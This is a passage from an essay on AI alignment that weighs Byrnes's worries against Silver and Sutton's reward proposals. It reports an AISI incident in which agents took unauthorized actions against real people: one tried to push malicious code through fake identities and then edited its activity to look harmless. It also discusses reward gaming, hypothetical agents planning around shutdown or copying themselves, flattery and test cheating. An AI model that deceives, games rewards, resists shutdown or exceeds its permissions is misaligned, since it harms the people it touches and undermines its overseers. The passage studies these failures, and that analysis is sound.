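Many of the successes depended on what Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align reinforcement learning agents, calls "the usual agent debugging loop" (*“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, 2025). Developers train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like its behavior, they turn it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time.

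The loop works only if people can see and undo the failures. Byrnes argues that an agent good enough at planning in the real world would plan around a likely shutdown, much as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide its intentions or copy itself to other computers.

Garfinkel expects smaller failures to give people some warning before larger ones. Byrnes worries that developers would train the warning signs away and believe they had solved the problem. Ofria's self-copying programs show that a failure can disappear during testing even when the programs do no planning. Still, no success or failure so far tests Byrnes's prediction about far more capable agents.

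Byrnes wrote the essay in response to Silver and Sutton, who want future agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their actions. Today, people often reward an AI's advice before anyone knows whether it works. Silver and Sutton would instead base the reward on measured results, such as exam scores. If a user wanted to get fitter, a neural network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's satisfaction would help adjust the network over time.

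This directly answers Russell, because the objective would not have to be right at the start. Silver and Sutton suggest that if an agent began making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other. They admit that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that agents acting alone for long periods would give people fewer chances to intervene.

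Byrnes objects that an agent could game every signal of this kind. It could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker, or force the user to report being satisfied. A clever method for choosing among rewards doesn't help if all of them are dangerous. Rewarding only the next hour's results would reduce the danger but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Sophy's training shows that revising a reward can work when people can judge the behavior for themselves. GPT-4o's flattery shows what can go wrong when the agent influences their judgment. Byrnes's examples of coercion go far beyond either case, but Silver and Sutton do not explain how their method would prevent them.

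Byrnes was probably too optimistic about existing models. In a comment on the essay, Byrnes predicted that AI companies would very soon fix the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 without new ideas. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model in an analysis of its cybersecurity tests had sometimes tried to cheat. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often, which suggests that the details of training matter as well as the strength of the optimizer.

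### An agent on the open internet

A week later, AISI discovered a more serious problem. It had given AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, with internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that agents in 10 of the 122 runs took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm.

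The agent's task was to solve the challenge. Nobody had told it to deceive people, but its instructions did not specifically forbid such methods. This is good evidence for a modest form of Russell's version, in which an agent with many possible actions sacrifices something its task leaves out. It also shows that an agent can go wrong this way without being a superhuman maximizer.

Nine of the 10 runs that went wrong used Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 runs. The other was one of 35 runs that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates may not apply elsewhere. Some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left behind, so the runs were not independent. Faulty instructions also led some agents to believe that they could not solve the challenge by permitted means, although others misbehaved with correct instructions.

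It is also unclear what the agent believed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent concluded that the code-sharing site GitHub was probably real but seems to have thought that the developers were part of the test. That would make its behavior less alarming, but AISI described its own early evidence on this point as mixed.

The incident exposes a gap in Garfinkel's argument, because these agents reached real people during a test, before anyone had decided that they were safe to use this way. It also somewhat supports Byrnes's worry, because when someone challenged the malicious code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. But the failure was visible and reversible. AISI stopped every run within an hour of a security alert, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment.

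### What catalogues and headlines leave out

The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists the AISI case as one incident. An incident database has no entries for the 112 runs without such actions, and Krakovna's list has none for projects that never produced a hack. Headlines, by contrast, overrepresent successes. AlphaZero and AlphaFold became famous because they worked, and companies rarely announce the projects they abandon.

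Suppose researchers carry out 10,000 optimization projects. A catalogue might list the same 80 striking failures, and newspapers might report the same 20 triumphs, whether 100 or 2,000 of the projects produced perverse solutions. A project that fails six times before researchers fix it may also appear only once, as a success. Catalogues and news reports therefore cannot show whether Yudkowsky is right about "most" objectives, or Russell about what "often" happens.

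Estimating a rate requires counting all the attempts, including the uneventful ones. A search by Anthropic came closer to doing this. After four other incidents in which a misconfiguration connected its model Claude to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged and found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

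This suggests incidents this severe are rare in the transcripts Anthropic searched. But the search covered only one kind of failure, and it could have missed incidents that Claude did not recognize. The AISI tests produced a much higher rate because they used difficult hacking tasks with some safeguards switched off. Neither figure measures how often an optimizer would go wrong on an ordinary open-world task.
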